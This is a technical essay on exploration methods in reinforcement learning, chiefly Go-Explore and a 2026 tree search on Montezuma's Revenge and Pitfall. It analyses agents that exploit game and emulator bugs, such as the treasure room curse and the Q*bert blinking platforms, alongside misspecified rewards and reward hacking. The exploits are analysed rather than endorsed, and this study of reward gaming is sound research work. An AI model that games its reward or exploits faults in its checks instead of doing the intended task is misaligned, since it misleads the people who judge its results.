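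"Intelligent Go-Explore" tests a version of Go-Explore in which a foundation model chooses where and how to explore, but not on Montezuma's Revenge. Its tasks include the Game of 24, in which the player must combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24; BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions such as placing one object next to another; and text adventures, including one in which the agent has to find ingredients and cook a meal. The paper also replaces the model's choices with simple rules, one at a time, to show which decisions mattered. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

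| Version | Game of 24 | BabyAI, hardest task | Cooking game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model makes all the choices | 100 | 84 | 92 |
| Random actions | 68 | 24 | 0 |
| Random choice of state | 96 | 48 | 76 |
| Archive keeps every state | 93 | 64 | 64 |
| Original Go-Explore | 38 | 4 | 0 |

The model's choice of actions made the most difference on all three tasks. Its choice of state also helped, and the effect was clear in BabyAI. But each game other than the Game of 24 had only 25 runs, so the smaller differences could be noise.

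The comparison in the last row is harsh on the original Go-Explore, which is built to take an enormous number of random actions. It used over a billion frames in the Atari experiments, while the BabyAI budget was 250 steps. The test shows that a language model can make good use of a small number of steps. Lu and colleagues present this approach as a way to avoid hand-made domain knowledge. In a sense, it replaces that knowledge with what the model learned from its training text, such as that keys open doors and that recipes need ingredients, but nobody has to write this down again for each new game.

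The method also relies on the language model to specify part of the goal. The model's judgments of what is interesting can match what people care about much more closely than visit counts can, but they can also be wrong in ways that are hard to predict. Visit counts avoid this kind of error because they only record how often a state has been reached.

### Tree search without cells

Go-With-Uncertainty (GowU), a search method that Mhammedi and Cohan published in 2026, drops both Go-Explore's cells and its archive of everything visited. On Montezuma's Revenge, it runs 128 copies of the game, called particles, in four groups of 32, with sticky actions on during the search.

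In each round, every particle picks a random action and mostly repeats it for 5 to 15 decisions. A particle that loses a life is dead. The group's winner is the living particle with the highest score. Ties are common when rewards are sparse, and they go to the particle in the most unfamiliar state, as measured by RND's prediction error. All dead particles restart from the winner's state, while the other survivors carry on. After 10 to 20 rounds, the whole group moves to the winner's state, and a group whose best score has fallen behind the overall leader moves to the leader's state. If an entire group dies, its particles go back one to three rounds and try again.

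RND therefore serves a different purpose than it did in the original curiosity experiments. Its prediction errors are used only to break ties between states that the program has already reached, not to train an agent to seek out high errors. Because the program can reload those states, it doesn't matter that the errors along the route have faded. The errors are still essential to the search, which failed to complete the first level when Mhammedi and Cohan picked at random from the surviving states instead.

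Over 100 runs of 400 million frames each, the search found routes worth 98,249 points on average. In the 2021 paper, Go-Explore's exploration phase without domain knowledge averaged 24,758 points after 2 billion frames in a deterministic game. The search is evidently much more efficient than that phase, though longer training and segmented demonstrations may explain some of the gap that remains after robustification.

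GowU could be vulnerable to deceptive rewards because it puts the score first. A particle that uses a key on a nearby door gains 300 points and ranks above one that still holds its keys, so the program may discard the better state. Go-Explore with domain knowledge protects such states from being discarded. In Montezuma's Revenge, the mistake probably does less harm than it seems, because the key in the first room reappears after a while.

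The 2026 comparison includes Go-Explore only without domain knowledge. It also includes MEME, the successor to Agent57, and BYOL-Hindsight, a curiosity method designed to ignore unpredictable noise. Adding the remaining versions of Go-Explore shows how much the conditions matter:

| Method | Loads states | Sticky actions while exploring | Domain knowledge | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go-Explore, 2021 | yes | no | yes | 1,731,645 |
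| GowU, 2026 | yes | yes | no | 196,312 |
| Policy-based Go-Explore, 2021 | no | yes | yes | 97,728 |
| Go-Explore, 2021 | yes | no | no | 43,791 |
| BYOL-Hindsight | no | yes | no | about 14,500 |
| MEME | no | yes | no | 9,429 |

GowU counts as having no domain knowledge here, although it includes one game-specific rule to stop the search from using a bug. Its result shows that a search can do very well without a deterministic emulator or hand-made cells, as long as it can load states. The two methods at the bottom use neither saved states nor domain knowledge, which are the conditions that critics of the 2018 announcement had asked for. Both beat the average human player but score less than half as much as an expert.

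## Game and emulator faults found by search

Every level of Montezuma's Revenge ends in a treasure room, where the explorer collects gems worth 1,000 points each until the game moves on to the next level. In 2019, Ecoffet and colleagues noticed that Go-Explore had found a sequence of actions after which the game never moves on and gems keep appearing, so the agent can score indefinitely. A few players already knew about this bug, which Ecoffet and colleagues found in a list of Atari easter eggs under the name "treasure room curse".

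### How the curse took over the archive

Of the 57 runs that solved level 1 without domain knowledge, 51 used the curse in their highest-scoring route. The best agent of 2019 earned about 12,500 points per level, so 13 extra gems are worth more than a level of normal play.

The rules of the archive probably helped. An agent in the cursed room keeps coming back to similar screens with more points, so its new route keeps replacing the stored one. Each replacement also resets the count of how often the program has chosen that cell, because Ecoffet and colleagues reasoned that a new route might be a better place to explore from. In these runs, a cell's weight in the selection was roughly

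$$w = 1 + \frac{0.1}{\sqrt{c + 0.001}} + \frac{0.3}{\sqrt{s + 0.001}},$$

where $c$ is the number of times the program has chosen the cell since the last replacement and $s$ is the number of times it has seen the cell.

A cell that has been chosen 1,000 times and seen 10,000 times has a weight of about 1.01. Finding one new gem resets $c$ to zero, which raises the weight to about 4.2. If the program then chooses the cell once without finding anything better, the weight falls to about 1.1. A cell that kept producing gems would therefore have repeatedly had about four times the usual chance of selection.

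### Filtering the demonstrations

In the robustification phase, a route that used the curse would have set a target score that the neural network could reach only by using the curse too, or by playing extraordinarily well. To remove these routes before training, Ecoffet and colleagues dropped every route that ended below the highest level in that run's archive.

Suppose a run's archive contains a route with 80,000 points that ends in the treasure room of level 1, and another with 20,000 points that reaches level 2. The filter drops the first and keeps the second. This works because the curse prevents the agent from leaving the room, so an agent that reached level 2 can't have triggered it on level 1. The filter can't detect the curse on the highest level in an archive, but that was a small risk here because only one run got past level 2.

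Ecoffet and colleagues do not describe fixing the game itself, so the network could have rediscovered the curse during training. It evidently did not do so on level 1, because the finished agents completed that level in 99.8% of test games.

The exploration phase averaged 57,439 points in these runs, compared with 43,763 for the trained networks. The higher figure presumably includes many gems from the cursed room, because the filter applied only to the routes chosen for training. The gap therefore may not mean that training lost some of what the search had found.

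The search used no domain knowledge, but the filter depended on knowledge of the level number and on someone having noticed the bug. In effect, the researchers compared the score with a separate measure of progress and discarded the routes where the two disagreed.

### Why the level number helped

Runs with domain knowledge spent less time on the curse. Their cells included the level number, and Ecoffet and colleagues multiplied each cell's weight by

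$$0.1^{\,L - l},$$

where $l$ is the cell's level and $L$ is the highest level in the archive. Suppose an archive has 900 cells on level 1 and 100 on level 2, with otherwise equal weights. Without this factor, the program picks a level 2 cell 10% of the time. With it, the total weight of level 1 falls from 900 to 90, and level 2 gets 53% of the picks. Once a run reaches level 5, a cell in the first treasure room has only a ten-thousandth of its ordinary weight.

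The factor gives no protection on the highest level reached so far, because the exponent there is zero. But the curse requires a specific sequence of actions, so some attempts leave the treasure room normally, and the search then shifts to the new level. None of the highest-scoring routes in these runs used the curse, and Ecoffet and colleagues did not need the filter.

The level weight made the search favor progress through the pyramid without changing the reward. Such progress is close to what people want from a player, but the score did not reflect it in this one room. The researchers could add this weight only because they knew that the game has levels and that later ones matter more.

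The preprint of the 2021 paper keeps the level weight for runs with domain knowledge but doesn't mention the curse or a filter. Without domain knowledge, Ecoffet and colleagues report an average of 24,758 points for the exploration phase after 2 billion frames, less than half the 2019 average after 1.2 billion. Part of the drop may come from a new scoring rule, which counted a score only if the route reached the end of an episode, usually by losing every life. They introduced the rule for games such as Skiing, where an agent with a good score midway may be certain to lose points later. If nothing in the treasure room can kill the explorer, the rule would also have excluded most cursed routes, because those episodes would rarely end. This is a guess, since the two versions also group screens into cells differently.

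### A million points recorded as a loss

The 2021 supplement describes two more faults, both in the Arcade Learning Environment rather than the original game. In one, the score rolls over to zero when it passes 1 million. Because the reward is the change in score, the emulator records this as a huge negative reward.

Suppose an agent with 999,800 points opens a door worth 300. The true score is 1,000,100, but the game stores only 100. The software computes $100 - 999{,}800 = -999{,}700$, a million less than the 300 points earned. Over a whole game, the recorded total is the true score with the millions removed, so a game worth 1,731,645 points would be recorded as 731,645.

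This fault caps an agent's recorded total at 999,999. The best policy for the recorded reward is to play until the score is just below a million and then stop collecting points. The game's scoring rules are fine, but the reward is misspecified because of an error in the code that turns the score into a reward.

Ecoffet and colleagues patched the environment to remove the false loss, which let them compare their agents with the human record of about 1.2 million. They write that no earlier work had scored close enough to a million on this game to trigger the bug. Their own 2019 agents had passed a million, so some correction was presumably in place by then.

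Unlike the curse, the rollover gives an agent no reason to seek it out. A search for high scores is good at finding bugs that raise the score. Bugs that lower it are found only if the agent gets far enough to run into them and someone notices that the numbers look wrong.

### Lives as a way to save time

The other emulator fault stops an agent on its last life from advancing to the next level, although the original game allows it. This affected policy-based Go-Explore, which has to return to a cell by playing the game. Its agents often reached the treasure room on their last life and could not advance.

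The agents ran out of lives because they had learned to sacrifice them. Losing a life in Montezuma's Revenge doesn't reduce the score, and the explorer reappears where it entered the room. The agents used this to get past hazards or to return to the entrance more quickly. Death can also be a shortcut in Pitfall. In 2019, Ecoffet and colleagues had described losing a life in Montezuma's Revenge as a pure waste of time, since it only takes the agent back to a place it has already seen. That is correct for a search that can load any saved state, but an agent that has to walk back can sometimes get there faster by dying.

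Ecoffet and colleagues dealt with the bug by ending the episode at the first death, for this version of the algorithm only. They point out that this doesn't make the game easier. It does change the task, however, because the agent has only one life and can no longer benefit from dying. The change removed the emulator bug and the agent's use of deaths together, and there is no separate measurement of how much those deaths had helped.

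Sacrificing lives is hard to classify. It isn't a bug, and it gets the explorer further through the pyramid, so an observer might well call it clever play. But it would be a poor result for someone who wanted a robot to learn from this game to avoid lasers.

The last-life bug can't have caused the treasure room curse, even though both keep the agent in the same room. The 2019 search ended every episode at the first death, so an agent that triggered the curse had not yet lost a life.

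### Two exploits in Q\*bert

Search also finds faults in games where points are frequent. In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms and earns points by changing their color, so even a weak agent scores. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained agents on this and seven other Atari games with evolution strategies, a method that dates from the 1970s. It works like this:

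1. Start with a neural network that plays the game, in this case with about 1.7 million weights.
2. Make 798 copies and add small random changes to the weights of each.
3. Play one game with each copy.
4. Move the original network toward a weighted average of the 50 highest-scoring copies, and repeat.

In one of the resulting solutions, the agent completes the first level and then jumps from platform to platform, apparently at random. The platforms start to blink and the agent rapidly gains points, reaching almost 1 million before time runs out, but the game does not advance to the next level. Chrabaszcz and colleagues could not explain why this happens.

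The network could not trigger the bug reliably. In 30 test games with no-op starts, it scored low in 22. The average was 263,242 points with a standard deviation of 433,050, as one would expect if eight games scored about 975,000 and the other 22 a few thousand each. Someone who saw only the average would probably picture a very strong player, but the agent usually played badly and sometimes triggered the bug. The other two training runs on Q\*bert averaged 16,673 and 5,137 points.

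In the other solution, the agent gathers some points and then stops trying to complete the level. It waits until an enemy is right next to it and jumps off the pyramid, and the enemy follows and dies. Chrabaszcz and colleagues say that the agent loses a life but earns enough points from the kill to gain a new one, so it can do this over and over.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives a different account, in which the game doesn't count the jump as a lost life, a bug that was already known. The loop is a score exploit if the agent loses a life and earns it back, but an environment fault if the game fails to subtract the life. Chrabaszcz is an author of both papers, and the account by Lehman and colleagues is the later one, so it may be a correction, but neither paper reports a check of the game's life counter.

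The blinking platforms were a new discovery. Lehman and colleagues report that even the original developers of Q\*bert, who had worked on a different version, didn't know about them.

Some design choices made these exploits easier to find. Chrabaszcz and colleagues let each episode continue after a death so that agents could learn strategies that span several lives, and the loop is one. They also kept rewards at full size instead of clipping them. In Alien, one agent picked up an item that made it invincible and waited where enemies appear, collecting points for each one. It did not react when the invincibility ran out.

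The same algorithm that found a decades-old bug in one game got stuck in others. In Seaquest, its agents dived to the bottom of the sea, shot left and right, and soon died because they never went up for oxygen. This looks like a deceptive reward, since surviving longer would have earned more.

### Go-Explore's score on Q\*bert

The exploration phase of Go-Explore reached 999,975 points on Q\*bert in the 2021 experiments. It is tempting to assume that it had found the blinking platforms too, but Ecoffet and colleagues don't say how it got there. Q\*bert also wasn't the only game with such a score:

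| Game | Go-Explore, exploration phase | Best earlier score | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video Pinball | 999,999 | 656,572 | 17,668 |
| Yars' Revenge | 999,998 | 93,680 | 54,577 |
| Frostbite | 999,990 | 10,003 | 4,335 |
| Q\*bert | 999,975 | 26,172 | 13,455 |
| Road Runner | 999,900 | 67,962 | 7,845 |
| Asterix | 999,500 | 274,491 | 8,503 |

It is very unlikely that six games would end within 500 points of a million by coincidence. The obvious explanation is the rollover, which Ecoffet and colleagues report patching only for Montezuma's Revenge. If passing a million costs a million, the best recorded score is the last one before it. Q\*bert scores come in steps of 25, so 999,975 is the highest possible score below a million. It is also an average over five runs, which means that every run must have stopped at exactly that number. (Lehman and colleagues write that Q\*bert's counter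 already rolls over at 99,999. But recorded scores near a million imply that the emulator keeps track of at least one more digit.)

These figures therefore reflect the counter's maximum and are little evidence of how the agent played. Given the usual limit of just under two hours of game time, the Q\*bert routes averaged at least 150 points a second. The blinking platforms, the enemy loop, some other fault or very fast ordinary play could explain that rate. Telling them apart would require watching the recorded games.

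### Searching for faults on purpose

Ecoffet and colleagues suggested in 2019 that companies could use this kind of search to find bugs before releasing a game or simulator. Game developers were already working on similar ideas. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes Wuji, a 2019 testing system that combines evolutionary search with deep reinforcement learning and rewards its agents for both progress and exploration. Wuji found three new bugs in two commercial combat games, and the developers confirmed them.

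A testing system needs an *oracle*, which is a way to recognize a bug when an agent runs into one. Wuji used four oracles derived from 1,349 real bugs. Because the oracles are separate from whatever guides the agent, it can explore freely, and no one has to guess in advance which behavior will expose a fault. Atari benchmarks normally lack a separate oracle because the score is used both to guide the agent and to judge the result.

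The survey also mentions a series of studies at Electronic Arts that tested games by maximizing coverage, or how much of the game the agents reach. Go-Explore suits this goal well because it keeps adding places to its archive whether or not they earn points. *Go-Explore Complex 3D Game Environments for Automated Reachability Testing* (2022) used it to look for places that players should or should not be able to reach, a common source of bugs in large game worlds. The program can also use the game's navigation mesh, a map of where characters are meant to walk, to steer toward unreached places.

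This version covered maps of 1.5 by 1.5 kilometers within 10 hours on one machine, with many agents running in parallel inside a single copy of the game. The tests used three levels built in Unreal Engine 5. The reported result is coverage, not a count of bugs. If the search fails to reach a spot on the navigation mesh, the spot may be blocked or the search may have been too weak, so a person still has to check.

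*Inspector* (2022) relies on curiosity and uses only the screen image. It found two potential bugs. In a corner of a shooter's map, the player could jump and then stand in midair. In an action role-playing game, stepping toward a certain rock put the player inside it. Neither bug would obviously have earned an agent points, so training an agent to maximize the score would not have encouraged it to find them.

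To find out how much automated testers miss, researchers in a 2021 experiment described in the survey planted 45 bugs in three simple games and measured what share each group of testers found. They also collected 427 recordings of human play to see how closely the automated testers resembled people. A later method from the same line of research changes the reward so that an agent avoids paths that earlier tests covered.

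The treasure room curse and the blinking platforms show that search can uncover faults, but nobody knows how many others it missed in the same games. Researchers can measure a search method's success rate by planting bugs.

### Creative discovery or failed specification

Researchers disagree about whether to admire these finds. Lehman and colleagues collected 90 accounts of surprising results from researchers in evolutionary computation and artificial life, then chose 32 and sorted them into four groups. They put the Q\*bert exploits under "unintended debugging", where a search reveals and uses an unknown bug. Another group, "misspecified fitness functions", covers cases where the measure of success differs from what the experimenter meant.

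"The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution" defines creativity as producing something original and effective, and argues that evolution in a computer often meets this standard. It also argues that exploits, though often frustrating for researchers, expose flaws that would otherwise have stayed hidden. In an early attempt to evolve swimming creatures, the simulator calculated motion step by step with a simple method whose errors built up when something moved fast. Some creatures evolved to exploit these errors by twitching small body parts very quickly, which propelled them through the water at unrealistic speeds. After the programmers fixed this and a similar bug, the creatures evolved many forms of movement that obeyed the laws of physics.

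A numerical overflow from 1997 offers a useful comparison with Montezuma's Revenge. Robert Feldt was evolving a controller to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. Almost at once, the program produced nearly perfect solutions, even for heavy bombers, which made him suspicious. The controllers had learned to create a force too large for the computer to store, so the value rolled over to zero and counted as a perfectly gentle landing. The search found this fault quickly because it rewarded disastrous landings, whereas the overflow in Montezuma's Revenge punished good play. Feldt's experience led to early work on using evolution to test software.

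The less flattering view is that the researchers rewarded the wrong thing. Lehman and colleagues also present this view, writing that experimenters tend to overestimate how well a number captures the success they have in mind, and that it is often easier for evolution to exploit the number than to do the task. Peter Krcah, for example, wanted to breed creatures that jump. His simulator worked correctly, but two different rewards produced creatures that scored well without jumping. He first rewarded the height of their center of gravity, and some became tall towers that never moved. He then rewarded the height of whichever block had started closest to the ground, and evolution produced a heavy head on a long pole, which fell over and swung its foot into the air.

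It isn't always clear whether a search has exploited a misspecified fitness function or exposed a bug in the simulator. In another story from Lehman and colleagues, a team searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms using a physicists' model of the forces between them. The program placed all the atoms at the same point. When the physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, the team asked why the model had allowed it. After a patch, the search broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. Lehman and colleagues classify this as misspecified fitness, but the energy model was both the simulator and the measure of success, so the case fits equally well under debugging.

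The treasure room curse is easier to classify. It is reasonable to call it a bug, because the score is a fair measure of play in most of the game and a small repair to the treasure room would make it fair there too. It is also reasonable to credit the search with finding a way to trigger the curse. But "effective" overstates the result, since the cursed agent is effective only at collecting points and can never finish the level. Players had also described the curse before, so it wasn't an original discovery.

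The problem can still partly be blamed on the reward specification, because a different reward would have made the bug harmless. If agents earned points only for finishing levels, the cursed room would be worth nothing, even if no one knew about it. This matters because designers can't repair faults they haven't found. But such a reward would be far sparser. An agent would have to finish an entire level before learning anything, which RND rarely managed even with points for keys, doors and gems.

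Ecoffet and colleagues describe the same trade-off in their 2021 paper. Designers add frequent rewards to guide an agent that explores poorly, but these rewards are a common cause of unintended behavior. An algorithm that explores well needs less guidance, so its designers can reward only the result they want. Go-Explore's search depends much less on points than RND's agents do, so it would have suited this approach on Montezuma's Revenge, but the benchmark measures success in points.

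## Pitfall and the penalties that teach agents to stand still

An agent can explore Montezuma's Revenge without losing points, but in Pitfall many mistakes, such as touching a rolling log, take away a few points, sometimes only one. The player runs through a jungle of 255 rooms, swinging on ropes over water and jumping over crocodiles, trap doors and logs. The only way to earn points is to find treasures. There are 32, worth between 2,000 and 5,000 points each and 112,000 in total. The game ends after 20 minutes even if the player has lives left.

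The score starts at 2,000, so a perfect game ends at 114,000, which is also the human world record. Agents get no credit for the starting points because their reward is the change in score.

### Why agents stop moving

Suppose that on each attempt an agent wanders around, picks up 50 penalties of 1 point each, and finds one average treasure with probability $p$. Its expected score is

$$3{,}500\,p - 50,$$

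while standing still always scores 0. Wandering pays only if $p$ is above 1/70, or about 1.4%.

If $p$ is 1 in 10,000, wandering loses 49.65 points on average, so standing still is better until the agent learns to play well. If $p$ is 2%, wandering gains 20 points on average, but the agent has a 55% chance of finding nothing in its first 30 attempts. If that happens, it has seen only losses and will probably learn to stand still. It then can't find the treasure that would correct its estimate.

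In 2019, Ecoffet and colleagues reported that ordinary reinforcement learning on Pitfall produces agents that stand completely still or move back and forth near the start. The published scores they collected run from −286 for DQN to −30 for an improved version and 0 for Rainbow. The improvement probably came only from agents learning not to play. Curiosity didn't help much either, since RND scored −3.

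Pitfall's reward is deceptive because avoiding penalties is the easiest early gain and leads the agent away from the treasures. The reward is still correctly specified, since the policy with the highest possible score collects all 32 treasures, which is also what a person would call playing well. A person who knows that the treasures exist will accept losing a few points to reach one.

Pitfall scores are also harder to inflate than Montezuma's Revenge scores because the treasure is limited. Unless the game has an undiscovered bug, an agent can't earn more than 100,000 points without collecting at least 27 of the 32 treasures. A high score is therefore strong evidence of the intended behavior.

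### How clipping changed the value of a treasure

Clipping rewards to between −1 and +1 lets researchers use the same learning settings for every game, but it led agents to avoid strikes in Bowling. In Pitfall, it makes a 5,000-point treasure count as +1 and a 1-point penalty count as −1.

Suppose an agent can reach a 5,000-point treasure by a route on which it touches logs and loses 1 point ten times:

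| Behavior | Game score | Clipped reward | Reward multiplied by 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Take the treasure | 4,990 | −9 | 4.99 |

With clipping, the agent does better by leaving the treasure alone. In the wandering example, the expected reward becomes $p - 50$, which is negative even if the agent finds a treasure every time.

Whether clipping makes the reward misspecified depends on how well an agent can avoid hazards. A player who never touched one would collect 32 treasures for 32 clipped points, so the best policy would still be the one people want. Penalty-free routes exist for a good part of the game. The tree search that Mhammedi and Cohan published in 2026 discards any route with a penalty, and it still found routes worth 54,440 points on average. But that search could reload a saved state after every mistake, while a trained agent has to cope with sticky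 actions and will probably touch some hazards. If an agent incurs more than one penalty on average while collecting a treasure, it earns a higher clipped score by leaving that treasure behind. Clipping therefore makes the reward much more deceptive throughout the game, and probably also misspecified for some of the treasures.

The fix is to multiply all rewards by the same small number, which preserves their relative sizes. In 2019, Ecoffet and colleagues used 0.001 for Pitfall, so a treasure was worth 2 to 5 and a 1-point penalty became -0.001. These values are close enough to the clipped range that the other learning settings could stay the same. They write that learning in this game was nearly impossible with clipping but succeeded with scaling. They still clipped rewards in Montezuma's Revenge.

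Choosing a number by hand for each game gives up the convenience that clipping was meant to provide. For the 2021 version, Ecoffet and colleagues therefore calculated the multiplier from the demonstrations that the search had found:

$$m = \frac{10}{\mu_V},$$

where $\mu_V$ is the average size of the future reward along the demonstrations, with later rewards counting for less. If that average is 4,000, $m$ is 0.0025, so a 5,000-point treasure is worth 12.5 and a 1-point penalty costs 0.0025. The search itself doesn't need scaled rewards, since it only checks which of two scores is higher.

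Rescaling rewards can't help an agent that never finds a treasure. Pop-Art, a learning method that rescales rewards automatically instead of clipping them, scored −3 on Pitfall. A score near zero could therefore mean either that the agent never found treasure or that its training reward valued treasure too little to justify pursuing it.

Another training rule failed because it didn't account for penalties. To save time, the backward algorithm stops an attempt if its score is below the demonstration's score from 50 steps earlier. Suppose the demonstration loses a point at step 20 and the agent copies it exactly. At step 50, the algorithm stops the attempt because the agent's score of −1 is below the demonstration's score of 0 at step 0. For Pitfall, Ecoffet and colleagues let the agent fall up to 250 points behind before stopping an attempt.

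Policy-based Go-Explore, which returns to stored cells by playing the game instead of loading them, still clips the game's rewards to between −2 and +2, so a treasure offsets only two 1-point penalties. The agent can still learn because it is also rewarded for following a stored route. If a route runs through 40 cells to a treasure and incurs ten 1-point penalties, the agent earns 39 for the cells along the way, 3 for the last one and 2 for the treasure, and loses 10. Its total is 34, far more than it would get by standing still.

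### Scores and their conditions

The table gives average scores of trained agents. For comparison, the average human score is about 6,460 and expert players average 47,821.

| Method | Loads states | Domain knowledge | Random disturbance in the test | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go-Explore, 2018 | yes | yes | no-op starts | about 21,000 |
| Go-Explore, 2019 | yes | yes | both | 59,494 |
| Go-Explore, 2021 | yes | yes | both | 102,571 |
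| Go-Explore, 2021 | yes | no | both | 6,954 |
| Policy-based Go-Explore, 2021 | no | yes | both | 20,093 |
| GowU, 2026 | yes | no | sticky actions | 101,972 |
| BYOL-Hindsight | no | no | sticky actions | about 16,200 |
| MEME | no | no | sticky actions | 7,821 |

The 2019 version without domain knowledge isn't in the table because it found no treasure at all, which left nothing to train on.

When Lehman and colleagues announced Go-Explore in 2018, they wrote that no learning algorithm had previously scored above zero on Pitfall without human demonstrations. The 2019 preprint limits this claim to tests with some randomness. In the deterministic game, a planning method called SOORL had averaged about 200 points, and another method that used domain knowledge had reached 15,000. An agent that learned from YouTube videos of human play had scored 76,813, more than the 2019 version of Go-Explore.

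Go-Explore scored far better on Pitfall with domain knowledge, even though that knowledge consisted only of the room number and the explorer's position. In 2021 it averaged 102,571 points with this information. Without it, the average was 6,954, about the value of two average treasures. A longer search would not have closed the gap, since exploration runs of 5 billion frames without domain knowledge averaged only 7,875. Both versions beat the average human, but only the version with domain knowledge came close to finishing the game.

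Policy-based Go-Explore scored much lower than the version that loads saved states, although both had domain knowledge. Its score was still rising when training ended at 10 billion frames. The narrow clipping range may have contributed to the gap, but the policy-based version also had to explore with sticky actions on and return to each cell by playing. Ecoffet and colleagues do not test these differences separately.

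GowU nearly matched the best Go-Explore score without using room numbers or positions. Its ten training runs on Pitfall were very consistent, averaging between 97,090 and 105,589 points. Mhammedi and Cohan describe the method as not relying on domain-specific knowledge, which is mostly fair, but they wrote two rules for Pitfall. The search treats any loss of points as a failure, and it resets the game's 20-minute timer at every step by writing to the console's memory. The timer ran normally during training and testing.

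The search treats every penalty as a failure, which resembles an extreme form of reward clipping, and drops the attempts that incur one. ItStill keeps exploring because it breaks ties in score in favor of the least familiar state. The later training phase uses the game's own rewards, multiplied by 0.001, and counts an attempt as a success if it scores no more than 1,500 points below the demonstration.

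MEME and BYOL-Hindsight also earned points without loading states or using domain knowledge. Agent57 did too, but it was tested without sticky actions. Agents can evidently learn to score through ordinary play despite the penalties, but so far they have collected only a small share of the treasure.

### Rooms that look the same

The 2019 version of Go-Explore without domain knowledge used the same shrunken screen images as in Montezuma's Revenge. It reached 22 rooms and found almost all its cells in the first 500 million frames. Ecoffet and colleagues attribute this to the many Pitfall rooms that contain exactly the same objects and hazards, even though they are in different parts of the jungle.

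This causes trouble because the archive keeps only one route per cell. Suppose rooms 5 and 60 look alike and neither route has earned or lost any points. When the search first reaches room 60, the image matches the cell already saved from room 5. Since the new route is longer and scores the same, the program discards it. It can't load room 60 later to explore from there, which makes the rooms beyond it much harder to reach. The same happens at every other lookalike room, so the search stops finding new cells while much of the jungle is still unexplored.

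Using 16 gray levels in the images instead of 8 helped a little. The search kept finding new cells and reached up to 30 rooms, but the archive grew until the runs exhausted their 50 gigabytes of memory, still without finding a treasure. The extra gray levels separate some rooms that look nearly the same, but they also create many more cells for small differences within a room.

The room number solves the problem directly. Ecoffet and colleagues' program tracked it from the screen, as in Montezuma's Revenge, but also had to account for a tunnel under the jungle that moves the player three rooms at a time, and for the last room leading back to the first. With this information, the 2019 search visited all 255 rooms and found routes worth 70,264 points on average. It stopped finding new rooms after about 2 billion frames, but scores rose for another billion as it found better routes.

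The routes were still hard to turn into a reliable agent, because the neural network receives only the screen image, without the room number that had guided the search. Ecoffet and colleagues show two moments from one recording, in two rooms with the same blue pool, swinging vine, three rolling logs and scorpion. The route crosses one room from right to left and the other from left to right. The best clues to which way to go are the clock and the score at the top of the screen, which are small and keep changing.

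The network had some memory, but the backward algorithm gave it little practice in remembering where it had been, because attempts that started in the middle of the game left out the earlier rooms.

In 2019, all five attempts to train on full-length routes failed. Ecoffet and colleagues then cut the routes to their first ten minutes, half the length of a game, and ended each one at its last treasure. These shorter demonstrations scored about 35,800 points on average, and the best scored 45,643. The trained agents averaged 59,494, and their best game reached 107,363. The agents had clearly learned more than the routes they practiced, presumably because they kept collecting treasure in the ten minutes that the demonstrations left out.

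The long routes may have failed mainly because each attempt used only one demonstration, rather than because rooms look alike. Training on a single demonstration had also been unreliable in Montezuma's Revenge, and Ecoffet and colleagues say that several might have worked. In 2021 they trained on ten demonstrations that ran to the end of the game, and the average score rose to 102,571. They had also changed other parts of the training, so the extra demonstrations may not explain the whole increase.

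The 2026 results also count against lookalike rooms as the explanation. Mhammedi and Cohan describe a network that receives the last four frames, and they mention no memory of earlier rooms, yet it averaged about 102,000 points. Their agents trained on short segments of each route, which suggests that the length of the route was a large part of the difficulty. Lookalike rooms explain the failure of the image-based search much better, because adding the room number fixed that problem.

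### Dying to cross a room

When the explorer dies in Pitfall, the game puts it back at a fixed place on the left side of the screen. An agent that enters a room from the right can therefore die near the entrance and reappear on the far side, past the hazards in between. Ecoffet and colleagues call this "a form of teleportation". Partly for this reason, they let each Pitfall episode continue after a death, unlike in Montezuma's Revenge.

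The game's makers chose where the explorer reappears, so this shortcut is not an environment fault. It also isn't a clear score exploit, because the agent earns no points by dying and still has to reach the treasures. The shortcut uses up one of the agent's few lives but saves time in a game that lasts 20 minutes. A human player who noticed it might reasonably do the same.

The objection to an agent dying on purpose to save time is that crossing a room is supposed to test whether it can get past the hazards. The behavior counts as an exploit if a researcher wants to measure that skill, but not if the researcher only wants to know whether the agent can plan a long treasure hunt. The score goes up the same way in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the behavior is an exploit.

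When researchers choose what ends an episode, they determine whether an agent can learn that dying is sometimes useful. Mhammedi and Cohan's search counts losing a life as a failure, and their training attempts also end there, so their agents could not learn this. They still scored almost as much as the 2021 Go-Explore agents, which could continue after a death. Agents can therefore collect nearly all the treasure without dying on purpose.

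Neither team reports how often its agents died on purpose. Rerunning the trained agents with only one life would give an upper limit on how many points depended on the shortcut, because it would also remove any points earned after accidental deaths. To separate the two, researchers could make the explorer always reappear on the side where it entered. An agent that dies by accident would lose little, but one that relies on the shortcut would keep ending up where it started.

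## A robot arm rewarded only for finishing its task

An Atari game comes with its own score, but someone has to write a robot's reward. Ecoffet and colleagues open their 2021 paper with the example of a household robot that should go to a coffee machine. A reward for reaching the machine is easy to write but sparse. Rewarding the robot for getting closer gives it constant feedback but is deceptive if the direct path leads to a dead end. They add that such detailed rewards are a common cause of *reward hacking*, in which an agent maximizes its reward through behavior nobody wanted, such as knocking over furniture or driving through a wall to reach the machine.

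The best argument that stronger exploration reduces reward misspecification is that an agent able to find a sparse reward unaided doesn't need a detailed one, so its designers have fewer chances to make a mistake.

The coffee machine example may also point to a weakness in the argument. A robot rewarded only for arriving has just as much reason to drive through the wall, because that reward doesn't account for walls either.

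*Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) describes pass-or-fail rewards as widely used on real robots because they are simple and stable, although learning is slow without feedback during the task.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

Adding rewards to guide an agent toward its goal is called *reward shaping*. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm used it to teach an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around the starting point, collecting rewards on the part of each lap that headed toward the goal without losing any on the way back.

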